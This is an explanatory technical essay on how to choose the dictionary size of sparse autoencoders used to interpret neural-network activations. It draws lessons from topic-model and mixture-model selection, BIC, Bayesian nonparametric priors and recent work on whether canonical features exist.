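# Choosing the dictionary size of a sparse autoencoder: what topic-model and mixture-model selection teach

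## Sparse autoencoders, topic models and the number each must be given

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks up the internal signals of a larger one. When a language model processes a word, or a vision model a patch of an image, each layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Individual entries are hard to interpret because each often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE rebuilds the vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, the dictionary. Researchers hope that these directions will correspond to concepts, meaning properties of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog, that the larger network represents whether or not an SAE finds them.

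Anyone training an SAE must choose the dictionary size before training starts. Statisticians have faced similar choices for decades. A topic model summarises a collection of texts as a set of themes, and a mixture model divides data into groups. In both cases, the analyst must choose how many themes or groups to use. The statistical literature describes methods for making this choice and how those methods have failed. How much of it applies to SAEs depends on how similar the models are. Their training losses are mathematically close, but the models are much less alike in other respects.

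### Encoding and rebuilding one activation vector

The case for a large dictionary rests on a hypothesis called superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe it with a simple model in which an activation vector is a weighted sum of concept directions, and there can be more directions than the vector has entries. In that case the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, so some overlap, and a reading along one of these also includes some of the others. When only a few concepts are present at a time, a suitable decoder can still separate them.

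A toy case shows how an SAE attempts this. Take an activation vector with two entries and a dictionary of four latents. A latent is one learned unit of the SAE. It has an activation value, which changes with every input, and a decoder direction, which stays fixed once training ends. Let the four decoder directions be (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). The input is a French text about football, and the network represents "French" with strength 1 along (1, 0) and "football" with strength 2 along (0.6, 0.8). The activation vector is then

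x = 1·(1, 0) + 2·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6).

The SAE receives only these two numbers. Its encoder computes the activations of the latents:

a = ReLU(Ex + b)

Here E is a matrix with one row per latent, b holds one offset per latent, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. If the rows of E equal the decoder directions, Ex is (2.2, 1.6, 2.6, −2.2). The value for "French" is 2.2, although its true strength is 1, because the football direction overlaps with the French one. Adding offsets of −1.3, −1.7, −0.7 and 0 corrects for most of this overlap, and applying ReLU then gives a = (0.9, 0, 1.9, 0), with two latents active.

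The decoder adds up the active directions:

x̂ = Wa + c

The columns of W are the decoder directions, and c is a constant vector, which is zero here. The reconstruction is 0.9·(1, 0) + 1.9·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.04, 1.52), which is close to the original but slightly shorter.

Training adjusts E, b, W and c over a large set of activation vectors to reduce a loss with two parts:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The squared error ‖x − x̂‖² measures how far the reconstruction x̂ is from the input x. The L1 penalty ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the activation values, and λ sets its weight in the loss. With λ = 0.1, the toy input has a loss of 0.312, with 0.032 from the error and 0.28 from the weighted penalty. A higher λ sets more latents to zero and worsens the reconstruction.

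*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains an SAE this way, with 8,192 latents and a penalty weight of 0.01. On test images, the SAE's explained variance (the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures) was 0.9978. In *Model Directions, Not Words*, Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) write the loss with a penalty on the number of active latents instead of their summed size. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest activations for each input.

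Dictionary size, or width, is the number of latents an SAE has before training, which is four in the example. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input; the toy input used two. A dead latent never, or almost never, activates. Dead latents still count towards the dictionary size, so it can overstate how many latents an SAE uses. In *Beyond Top Words*, Joh and Yu (2026) trained SAEs on vectors that represent whole documents and varied both the dictionary size and the number of latents allowed per document. On two of their three text collections, when they allowed few active latents, a larger dictionary often had fewer latents that activated frequently enough to count.

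### Topics and mixture components

The standard topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan introduced in 2003. A topic in LDA is a probability distribution over words, and the user fixes the number of topics, K, in advance. LDA assumes that each document's mix of topics, θ, is drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of proportions that add up to one. For each word position, a topic is then drawn according to θ, and a word is drawn from that topic's distribution.

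Suppose one topic covers sport and another covers law, and a document has the mix θ = (0.7, 0.3). If the word "court" has probability 0.01 in the sport topic and 0.04 in the law topic, its probability at any position in this document is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.019. Fitting the model means inferring the topics and each document's mix from the observed words.

In a mixture model, each data point belongs to exactly one component. A Gaussian mixture, for example, treats a set of points as the union of K bell-shaped clouds. The fitted model may give a point a 60 per cent chance of belonging to one cloud and a 40 per cent chance of belonging to another, but these percentages express uncertainty about which cloud the point came from. In LDA, by contrast, a document can itself be a mix of topics, such as 70 per cent sport and 30 per cent law. Joh and Yu leave BERTopic, a popular method for clustering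 documents, out of their comparison for a similar reason. It groups documents but does not estimate the mix of topics in each one.

| | Mixture model | LDA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned units | K components, each a distribution over data points | K topics, each a distribution over words | Latents, each with a decoder direction |
| Make-up of one data point | One component | Proportions of topics that add up to 1 | Sum of a few directions with activations of any positive size |
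| Set before fitting | K | K | Dictionary size, and a separate control on sparsity |

In this respect, an SAE is more like LDA than a mixture model, because several latents combine to explain one input. Evidence from mixture models is still relevant to choosing the number of latents, but those models assume that each data point comes from a single component.

### From a topic model to the SAE loss

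Girrbach and Akata (2026) derive a formal link between SAEs and topic models in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, first posted in November 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They construct a variant of LDA for vectors, the continuous topic model, and show that under certain assumptions, minimizing the SAE loss gives this model's maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. A MAP estimate is the most probable value of the hidden quantities given the data, based on both how well that value explains the data and how plausible it was beforehand, according to a prior distribution.

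The continuous model represents a document as an embedding, a single vector x that a neural network produces. As in LDA, the document has a topic mix θ, and each of its N contributions has a topic drawn from θ. Each contribution is a vector rather than a word. It points roughly along its topic's direction μₖ and has a random positive strength, drawn from a gamma distribution with shape r and rate β. The embedding is the sum of these N vectors plus Gaussian noise of variance σ².

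The derivation first assumes that the directions are fully concentrated, so every contribution from topic k points exactly along μₖ. Each topic then affects x only through its total strength, Sₖ, and x equals the sum of the Sₖμₖ plus noise.

Next comes the limit of many small contributions. Let N have the average value ρ. Girrbach and Akata let ρ grow without bound while the shape r shrinks towards zero, in such a way that the product ρr approaches a finite number κ. Topic k receives about ρθₖ contributions. Gamma variables with the same rate add up to another gamma variable whose shape is the sum of the separate shapes, so

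Sₖ ~ Gamma(κθₖ, β).

The limit is there because squared error suits smooth scatter. In a simulation with three topics, embeddings made of five contributions form irregular clumps, while those made of 500 form round clouds around the value predicted from θ.

Assuming that topics are independent given θ, the total strength s, summed over all topics, follows a Gamma(κ, β) distribution. When κ is large, each topic's share of the total lies close to θₖ. Writing aₖ = sθₖ gives

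x = Wa + noise,

where the columns of W are the topic directions. This is the SAE decoder, apart from its constant vector, with a as the activations of the latents.

Bayes' rule then supplies the loss. The negative logarithm of the posterior probability, up to a constant, is

‖x − Wa‖²/(2σ²) + βs + (1 − κ) log s + Σₖ (1 − αₖ) log θₖ.

The squared error comes from the Gaussian noise, the two terms in s come from the gamma prior on total strength, and the last sum comes from the Dirichlet prior with parameters αₖ. Setting κ = 1 and every αₖ = 1 removes both logarithmic terms. Since the activations are never negative and the proportions add up to one, s is the sum of the activations, ‖a‖₁. What remains is

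‖x − Wa‖²/(2σ²) + β‖a‖₁.

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the loss of the toy example with λ = 2σ²β. The penalty weight λ should therefore be high when the embeddings are noisy or when total strength tends to be small. Setting αₖ = 1 treats all topic mixes as equally likely beforehand, so the prior does not favor documents with few topics. Exact zeros appear because the single best estimate often lies on the boundary, where some activations are zero.

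In this argument, replacing the random shares with θ requires a large κ, but the L1 loss appears at κ = 1. The formula also describes the most probable pair of s and θ, which may not give the most probable a, because a change of variables can move the maximum of a probability density. Here the change adds (K − 1) log s to the loss. This term falls without limit as s approaches zero, so it would make the empty code the best one. Setting κ = K cancels the term and gives the usual prior behind an L1 penalty, in which each activation is an independent draw from the same exponential distribution.

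The exponential prior does not require topics. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) also interprets the SAE loss as a MAP estimate, building on an argument that Bruno Olshausen and David Field made in the 1990s for sparse coding, an older method of describing data with a few entries from a learned dictionary. The topic model is therefore one of several generative models that lead to the same formula. The derivation shows that an SAE can consistently be treated as a topic model, but whether a trained SAE's latents behave like topics is an empirical question.

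For TopK SAEs, Girrbach and Akata keep the number of contributions finite instead of taking the limit of many small ones. A topic can then receive no contributions, so the prior gives positive probability to an activation of exactly zero. Finding the best set of active topics would then require searching a vast number of combinations. The TopK encoder approximates that search by selecting a fixed number of latents and setting the rest to zero. The user chooses that number; it is not learned by minimizing the loss.

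The loss doesn't determine the dictionary size either. The continuous topic model takes K as given, as LDA does, and the resulting loss penalizes the strength of activations but not the number of dictionary entries. A different prior can change this. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) derives a MAP objective that keeps the L1 penalty and adds a penalty for each dictionary entry, based on that entry's largest coefficient anywhere in the data. Unused entries add nothing to this penalty, but an entry adds to it even if only one input uses it. Ordinary SAE training has no such term, so the size must be chosen separately.

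### Where the likeness fails

SAEs usually have orders of magnitude more latents than topic models have topics. Joh and Yu fit topic models with 7, 20 and 47 topics, matching the categories that human annotators had assigned to their three collections. Zheng and colleagues use 50 or 100. SAE sizes usually start in the thousands. Girrbach and Akata train theirs with 3,072 latents for each collection, and AI laboratories have built dictionaries with millions. Someone choosing between 50 and 100 topics can read through both lists, but nobody can read through a million latents, so any check on an SAE has to use samples or run automatically. To compare their SAEs with ordinary topic models, Girrbach and Akata first merge the latents into at most 500 topics.

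An SAE's latents can also be treated as words instead of topics. Zheng and colleagues take an SAE with about 16,000 latents, count how often each one activates strongly in a document, and fit LDA to the counts, so that a topic becomes a distribution over latents. Dictionary size then corresponds to vocabulary size, and the number of topics is a further choice made afterwards. Decades of work on choosing K apply fairly directly if latents are topics. If they are closer to words, a large dictionary is unremarkable, and the useful question is whether it covers the material without too many rare or redundant entries. The loss does not determine which mapping is right, and a large SAE may well contain latents of both kinds.

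A decoder direction also lacks the built-in description that an LDA topic's word distribution provides through its most probable words. It is a list of positive and negative numbers in a network's activation space, and two directions can partly cancel each other when both are active. Girrbach and Akata have to add a separate step after training to learn which words tend to accompany each latent. Labels for latents therefore have their own errors, in addition to any in the dictionary.

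LDA and SAEs also differ in their data points. LDA links all the words in a document through a shared topic mix. Girrbach and Akata preserve something like this by giving the SAE one embedding per document, but an SAE for a language model usually trains on the activation vector of each token (a word or piece of a word), so it treats every token as a separate document. Lubana and colleagues show that the sparsity penalty amounts to a prior in which latents at different positions are independent and the typical number of active latents stays the same throughout a text. Their measurements on two language models contradict both assumptions. The preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variance in an activation vector, and the vectors needed more dimensions later in a text than at the start.

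The same mismatch appears in vision models, where neighbouring patches of an image often show the same object. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, replaced the independence prior with one that links neighbouring patches. On synthetic data with known concepts, the change improved recovery in 288 of 300 settings. On real activations from a vision model, the latents matched concepts better, but reconstruction was somewhat worse. The scattering of one concept over several latents can therefore be partly due to the independence assumption in the loss, though an analyst might blame the dictionary size.

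Classical LDA also solves a fresh estimation problem for every document, and sparse coding does so for every input, whereas an SAE runs its trained encoder once per input. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this as trading precision for speed, and researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap. This gap appears in the toy example. With the same four directions and λ = 0.1, the best possible code is about (0.97, 0, 1.97, 0) and has a loss of 0.297, while the encoder's code has a loss of 0.312. A large SAE can therefore score badly because its encoder misses good codes that its dictionary allows. Many recent topic models, unlike classical LDA, also use trained inference networks.

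In LDA, the data and the Dirichlet prior determine the number of topics in a document. For an SAE, the user sets L0 directly, as in TopK, or indirectly through the penalty weight, and L0 interacts with dictionary size. Joh and Yu tried sizes from 64 to 20,480 latents and allowed between 4 and 512 to be active per document. They then fitted LDA to the active latents and compared the topics with the human categories. Results were weakest for very wide dictionaries with very few active latents, and for dictionaries so small that every latent could be active at once. Among the settings that worked well, L0 increased with dictionary size. A claim that 16,000 latents work better than 4,000 therefore means little without the L0 of each dictionary.

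### Themes or handles for steering

Girrbach and Akata also conclude from their derivation that latents are themes that combine to describe an input, and that single latents are poorly suited to steering. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations as it runs. With an SAE, one typically fixes a chosen latent at a high value, decodes, and lets the model continue from the altered vector. In a lay summary of *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, they say that latents sometimes disappoint as "control knobs" because latents are themes.

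The derivation alone cannot establish this conclusion, because it covers how a sum of directions describes an embedding, not what the rest of a network does with an edited vector. The evidence has to come from steering experiments, and their results are mixed. AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades steered text for fluency, how well it follows the instruction and whether the target concept is present, first showed SAEs losing to simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, returned to the benchmark with latents they selected and labelled using human-tagged posts from Stack Exchange. Their SAEs came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but prompting the model still worked better.

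How well latents steer a model seems to depend a lot on which ones are picked. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) separates latents whose activation matches a concept in the input from latents whose direction pushes the output towards it, and finds that those with a strong effect on the output steer far better. This weakens the case for rejecting single latents altogether. Other results fit the thematic view better. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports better steering after adding in latents with similar directions. The rationale is that a larger dictionary splits one broad latent into several narrower ones, which scatters the signal among them. Zheng and colleagues steer with a weighted sum of all the latents in a topic. When they steered the prompt "A text about" with a topic about sports achievements,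 weak steering left the output on unrelated subjects, and stronger steering turned it to basketball.

Given this dispute, a dictionary size that works well for describing data may not work well for controlling a model through single latents.

### Checks that carry over

Despite these differences, three ways of testing a topic model have close counterparts for SAEs. One tests fit, scoring a topic model by the probability it assigns to held-out documents and an SAE by how well it reconstructs held-out activations. The scores are related because squared error is a log-probability under Gaussian noise, up to constants. However, LDA's score averages over every topic mix a document might have had, while the SAE loss uses a single code for each input. This difference matters when comparing dictionaries of different sizes, because a larger dictionary offers more candidate codes.

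Stability is the degree to which repeated training runs produce the same topics or latents. Each run orders them arbitrarily, so one has to match them across runs before comparing them. Zheng and colleagues found their latent-based topics at least as stable as word-based ones. However, they fitted those topics on top of one fixed SAE, so the result doesn't show whether a second SAE would have learned the same latents.

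Coherence measures how well the top words of a topic belong together. Judges, once human and now often language models, rate the words or take an intruder test, in which they try to spot a word from another topic. The scores can depend heavily on K. In Girrbach and Akata's comparison on text collections, the average rating of one neural topic model, TSCTM, fell from about 70 out of 100 with 50 topics to about 18 with 500. A latent's equivalent of top words is the set of texts that activate it most strongly. Joh and Yu have one language model write a label for each latent, then test whether another can predict from the label alone which documents activate it.

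Their results also show that one check can improve while another worsens. With 2,048 latents on a collection of newsgroup posts, raising the number of active latents per document from 8 to 32 cut the share of latents with reliable labels from 35.2 to 13.8 per cent, but raised agreement between the fitted topics and the human categories from 0.56 to 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. Good scores also need to be compared with a baseline. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

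## Deciding whether there is a true number to find

All of these checks compare dictionary sizes, and what counts as success depends on what the number of latents stands for. An analyst may want the number of concepts the network really represents, which would be a fact about the network. Or the analyst may want a number that is useful for some job, and 4,000 latents could suit one job and 64,000 another. Statisticians faced the same choice with mixture models. In *Model Selection for Mixture Models*, Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert (2018) use different methods depending on whether the model should describe the distribution of the data or sort the data into groups. They regard the search for a single "right" number as ill-posed.

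The true number of components is the smallest number that reproduces the distribution exactly, since any mixture of three components is also a mixture of four if the fourth has zero weight or duplicates one of the others. This number can be hard to determine from real data. Celeux and colleagues fitted three and then four Gaussian components to a set of enzyme measurements. With one prior, the four-component model split a component of weight 0.61 into two, with weights 0.38 and 0.23. With another prior, it added a tiny component of weight 0.012. All three fitted curves looked much the same.

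### When a mixture model recovers the true number

A mixture model can recover the true number of components if they have exactly the right shape, the method penalizes extra components, and there is enough data. In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst gives every number of components some prior probability and computes the posterior, which is the probability of each number given the data. The statistician Agostino Nobile proved in 1994 that the posterior probability of the true number then approaches 1 as data accumulate. The proof requires that a mixture distribution determine its components uniquely, apart from their order. According to *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022), Gaussian mixtures and most other common continuous mixtures meet this condition.

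A quicker method is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2ℓ + v ln n

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data), v is the number of free parameters and n is the number of observations. The analyst fits several models and keeps the one with the lowest BIC, so an extra component with p parameters must raise ℓ by more than (p/2) ln n. A superfluous component can fit only chance patterns, so its total gain stays small while the penalty grows. A real component raises ℓ in proportion to n, and this gain eventually exceeds the penalty, which grows only with ln n. The older Akaike information criterion uses the same penalty per parameter for every n and tends to select too many components.

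The usual justification for BIC fails for mixtures, because the parameters of a component with zero weight can take any values without changing the distribution. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) develops a corrected version for such cases, though the ordinary BIC still selects the true number in many of them. The best-known proof that it does so for mixtures, by Christine Keribin in 2000, relies on assumptions that *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) describes as strong.

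### More data, more components

Real clusters are rarely exactly Gaussian. Suppose that one is slightly skewed, and that an extra component with 10 parameters can mimic the skew, raising the log-likelihood by 0.001 nats (natural-log units) per observation. With 10,000 observations, the total gain is 10 and the penalty is 5 × ln(10,000), or about 46, so BIC rejects the component. With 1,000,000 observations, the gain is 1,000 and the penalty is about 69, so BIC accepts it. BIC starts to accept the component at about 55,000 observations, although the population is the same. A further 10-parameter component that gains only 0.0001 nats per observation becomes acceptable at about 670,000.

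Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved that Bayesian analysis has the same problem. As data accumulate, the posterior probability of any given finite number of components goes to zero if the data do not come from a finite mixture of the chosen component family, but such mixtures can approximate the true distribution arbitrarily closely. The proof also requires a prior that gives some weight to the good approximations, and mild regularity conditions that Gaussian components satisfy.

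The proof has two steps. With more data, the posterior concentrates on mixtures ever closer to the true distribution. But for any fixed K, all mixtures with at most K components stay some minimum distance from the true distribution, because otherwise the true distribution would itself be such a mixture. The posterior probability of K or fewer components therefore goes to zero, whatever K is.

In simulations, Cai and colleagues fitted Gaussian mixtures to samples of 50 to 10,000 points. When the data came from one or two Gaussian components, the posterior concentrated on the right number of components. When the data came from Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, the posterior kept shifting to higher numbers as the sample grew. This happened even when only 1 per cent of the data came from a Laplace distribution. On gene-expression data from mouse brain cells,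 the model found the accepted number of cell types with 100 cells, but increasingly more as the sample grew towards 3,008.

Setting a maximum number of components does not solve the problem. Cai and colleagues show that when the prior has such a cap, the posterior typically concentrates at the cap. *Modifications of the BIC* gives a related result for information criteria whose penalty becomes negligible relative to the sample size n. Under misspecification, these criteria eventually select a number whose best-fitting mixture is as close to the truth as any candidate allows. Celeux and colleagues report that on real data, BIC often selects the largest number tested. An estimate at the top of the tested range is therefore a warning sign, as is one that rises when the analyst refits the model to larger subsets of the same data.

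The extra components improve the fitted distribution, and someone who only wants to predict new data may welcome them. But the theorem is a reason not to read the number of components as a count of real groups.

### Models with an unlimited number of components

Dirichlet-process mixtures seem to remove the need to choose the number of components. The model has infinitely many, but any finite data set uses only some of them, and the analyst counts those. Under the prior, each new data point joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to the cluster's size, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a concentration parameter α. With α = 1, the expected number of clusters under this prior is about 10 for 10,000 points and about 14 for 1,000,000.

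The counterpart for topic models is the hierarchical Dirichlet process, which Yee Whye Teh and colleagues introduced in 2006. It works like LDA, except that the shared list of topics is unlimited, so nobody has to fix K in advance.

Researchers soon began to treat the number of clusters in use as an estimate of the true number. Geneticists, for instance, used a Dirichlet-process model to estimate how many populations 216 impalas came from. Miller and Harrison (2013) proved in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* that when the data come from a finite mixture and α is fixed, the posterior does not converge to the true number however much data there is, even if the components have exactly the right shape. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* treats the simplest case, in which all the data come from one normal distribution, and shows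 that the posterior probability of a single cluster goes to zero as the amount of data grows.

The cause is how the prior distributes cluster sizes. Given two clusters, it weights a division into sizes a₁ and a₂ in proportion to 1/(a₁a₂). For 100 points, splitting off a single point has weight 1/99, while an even split has weight 1/2,500, so the lopsided split is about 25 times as probable. The posterior tends to include a few tiny extra clusters because splitting one point off a good cluster lowers the prior probability only slightly and hardly changes the fit. Miller and Harrison blame misuse of the model rather than the model itself, since its estimate of the overall distribution remains excellent.

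Later work narrowed this result, which Miller and Harrison had proved for a fixed α. Most users instead give α a prior and learn it from the data. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, showed that learning α can restore consistency, because its posterior shrinks to zero and new clusters become ever less likely. Their general theorem covers components with bounded ranges that do not overlap, and most real data are much less tidy. The inconsistency theorem also does not directly cover the hierarchical Dirichlet process, in which each document mixes several topics. But under that model's prior, the expected number of topics also grows with the collection, so the topic count depends partly on how much text there is.

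### Counting separate clusters

Another response is to change what one counts. If two overlapping Gaussian components together describe one skewed cluster, an analyst sorting data into groups wants to count them as one. The integrated completed likelihood (ICL) does this by adding a charge for ambiguity to BIC. On a scale where higher is better, its usual approximation is

ICL = ℓ − (v/2) ln n − H

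where H = −Σᵢ Σₖ τᵢₖ ln τᵢₖ, and τᵢₖ is the probability that point i came from component k. A point that the model assigns with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 adds only 0.06 to H, while an evenly divided point adds 0.69.

This changes the outcome of the earlier example. Suppose the component mimicking the skew leaves 1 point in 100 evenly divided between itself and its neighbour. The entropy penalty is then about 0.007 nats per observation, seven times the gain in fit. Both totals grow in proportion to n, so more data will not reverse the result. Celeux and colleagues show the same effect in real data on 272 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, described by their length and the wait until the next one. A plot shows two groups. BIC slightly favours three components, the third apparently correcting for the non-Gaussian shape of one group, while ICL clearly favours two.

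ICL can wrongly merge real components that overlap heavily. It also depends on each point belonging to one cluster. In an SAE, two latents being active together doesn't indicate ambiguity, so the entropy term has no direct counterpart. The more general idea of penalizing whatever makes a solution unfit for its purpose still applies.

### Data with several features at once

The Indian buffet process, which Thomas Griffiths and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced in 2005, is closer to an SAE because it allows each data point any number of features. In the restaurant analogy, data points are customers and features are dishes. Customer n takes each dish already chosen with probability m/n, where m is the number of earlier customers who took it, and then tries a random number of new dishes, on average α/n. The expected number of dishes after n customers is α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). With α = 10, this is about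 98 features for 10,000 data points and 144 for 1,000,000. As with the Dirichlet process, the expected number of features grows with the amount of data.

The Indian buffet process also has no mechanism for detecting that two features are nearly the same. Bhattacharya and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering*, make this point about the beta process, the random distribution that underlies it. The beta process determines which features each data point has, but it does not group the features' directions. Other standard priors, which shrink unneeded directions towards zero, leave two near-copies as similar but distinct entries.

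They fix this by applying a Dirichlet process to the directions themselves, so that redundant ones merge exactly. In simulations with 5 and 10 true factors, the method found 5 and 10, while a popular shrinkage prior found 13 and 22. They proved that with enough data the method does not find too few factors, but no one has yet established whether it can find too many. An SAE has no merging step, so it may have more active latents than distinct directions.

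### How many concepts a layer could hold

For a neural network, one might hope to get the number from the network instead of the data. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) bound the number of neurons, d, that a layer needs to store m concepts when at most k are present at once. They assume that the layer adds up one direction per concept, as in superposition, and require that a weighted sum of the neurons recover each concept's strength to within a small error. Up to constant factors, k² ln m neurons are enough, and at least (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) are necessary. If the decoder can be nonlinear, an older theorem shows that about k ln(m/k) neurons are enough.

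The first bound implies that a layer of d neurons, with k concepts present at once, can hold about exp(cd/k²) concepts, where c is a constant that depends on the permitted error. Doubling the number of neurons squares this capacity. For a layer with 4,096 neurons and 16 concepts present at once, d/k² is 16, so the formula gives about 9 million concepts if c = 1 and about 79 trillion if c = 2. These estimates vary too much with c to set a dictionary size. A trained network may also use only a small part of the layer's capacity.

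### The dispute over a true list of latents

When SAEs first succeeded on language models, some researchers hoped they would settle the matter empirically. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic conjectured in 2023 that a large enough dictionary might identify a set of "true features". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a list of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its entries breaks down into simpler ones).

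Leask and colleagues studied eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two larger-model SAEs from Google's Gemma Scope collection. They moved latents between dictionaries and found that small dictionaries missed information that larger ones captured. They also trained further SAEs on the decoder directions of a large dictionary and found that many of its latents were combinations rather than atomic units. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into directions for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. They conclude that no single width gives a canonical list, and advise choosing the size to suit the task.

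The toy example from the start shows how latents for combinations of concepts arise even when the network has a definite list of concepts. The vector for a French text about football was (2.2, 1.6), and the best code using the "French" and "football" latents had a loss of 0.297. A fifth latent pointing straight at this vector, along (0.81, 0.59), achieves a loss of 0.270 on its own, because the L1 penalty is smaller for one activation of about 2.7 than for two that add up to about 2.9. The penalty therefore favors such latents when the dictionary is wide enough to include them.

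*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) takes this tendency to its limit. As the dictionary widens, the best solution keeps refining its categories until each ray of data (each direction in which a data point lies) has its own latent. The limit is unrealistic, since the argument needs about N²/2 latents for N data points. But it shows that the training objective keeps improving after the dictionary has captured the network's concepts, much as a mixture's log-likelihood keeps rising after the mixture has captured the real clusters.

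A BIC-style penalty would probably not identify a true number of latents either. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs on 300 million tokens. The activation vectors have 768 entries, so each latent has about 1,537 parameters, and BIC would penalize it by about 15,000 nats, or 0.00005 nats per token. This is only a rough analogy, because no proof supports using BIC for SAEs. But with such a small penalty, almost any mismatch between the SAE's assumptions and the activations would lead BIC to favor adding latents, and Lubana and colleagues' measurements suggest that such mismatches are large.

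Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the strongest defence of a true list in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list of M "atoms". They prove that if the data are rich enough to include every combination of K atoms at varied strengths, this list is essentially the only efficient one. Any smaller dictionary that still describes every vector exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many directions at once. This does not contradict Dorrell's result, because he considers a fixed data set and unlimited width, so each ray can have its own latent. Endlessly varied data would always contain rays that a finite dictionary lacks.

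Their second theorem concerns dictionaries with fewer than M latents, which only approximate the data. If the number of active latents is right, a dictionary of size m recovers every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant multiple of T(m), the combined frequency of all atoms after the m most common. Larger dictionaries therefore recover more atoms, starting with the most common. The guarantee is weak, because if the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms covered grows only with the square root of m. Simulated SAEs recovered many more.

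Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 per cent of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger dictionary. They attribute the fragmenting and combining of latents that others saw to dictionaries that were too small or allowed too few active latents. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries grew 128-fold while the number of active latents (L0) stayed between about 35 and 44, whereas Peng and colleagues raised it from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. In one test, a latent for words beginning with "a" became less reliable at middle sizes and recovered at the largest. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest.

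This is good evidence that some directions do not depend on an arbitrary choice of width, but it does not show that they are atoms, because a latent for a common combination could persist too. About 30 per cent of the directions did not persist, and the theory still needs testing on the token-by-token activations that Leask and colleagues used. The uniqueness theorem, like Nobile's result for mixtures, has the weakness of assuming that the model is exactly right. The theory also does not give a value for M. Average recovery of known concepts was best at the two largest sizes tried, so the tests do not show where the list ends. Even if the atoms exist, choosing a width still means deciding how rare a concept the dictionary should cover.

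### Agreement between runs is a weaker goal

If there is a true list of features, separate training runs should at least find the same one. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines an SAE as identifiable if, with unlimited data, independent training runs give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same activations, apart from the order and sign of the latents. Ordinary SAEs can fail this test even when their dictionaries agree. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents on the same input.

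They trace the instability to three features of ordinary SAEs and change each one. They allow negative activations, so that one latent replaces a pair pointing in opposite directions. They require latents that occur together to be distinct enough to tell apart, but only for combinations that appear in the data. Finally, they address the usual encoder's amortisation gap. The resulting SAEs were more stable than standard TopK SAEs and reconstructed the data better. The theory also requires the data to be dense and varied enough, and the reconstruction error to be low.

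These results weaken one part of the case against canonical units, since some of the disagreement between SAEs comes from how people build and train them. But Nelson and colleagues define agreement between SAEs of the same size, and they avoid assuming that true concepts exist. Runs with 4,000 latents could all agree, and so could runs with 64,000, and we still wouldn't know which list is closer to the network's own concepts.

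## Setting up a fair comparison of sizes

Neither theory nor agreement between runs determines the dictionary size, so an analyst has to train dictionaries of several sizes and compare them. The comparison can be misleading if the dictionaries differ in anything besides size. A wider dictionary needs more training data, tends to work best with more active latents, and may leave many latents unused.

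### The design of a sweep

A sweep trains SAEs at a series of widths on the same activations. The widths are usually powers of two, because adding a thousand latents matters much more to a dictionary of 2,000 than to one of 500,000. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) ran such a sweep in *Gemma Scope*. They trained SAEs at every power of two from 16,384 to 524,288 latents on a middle layer of each of two Gemma 2 language models, using the same penalty weights at every width. They also trained SAEs with about a million latents, but left them out of the sweep because they had used a different range of penalty weights for them.

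To give every run the same data, they stored the activations on disk. For one layer of the larger model, 8 billion tokens took up about 100 tebibytes, which was much cheaper than running the language model again for each SAE. The match was imperfect because runs went at different speeds and did not all see the same data in the same order.

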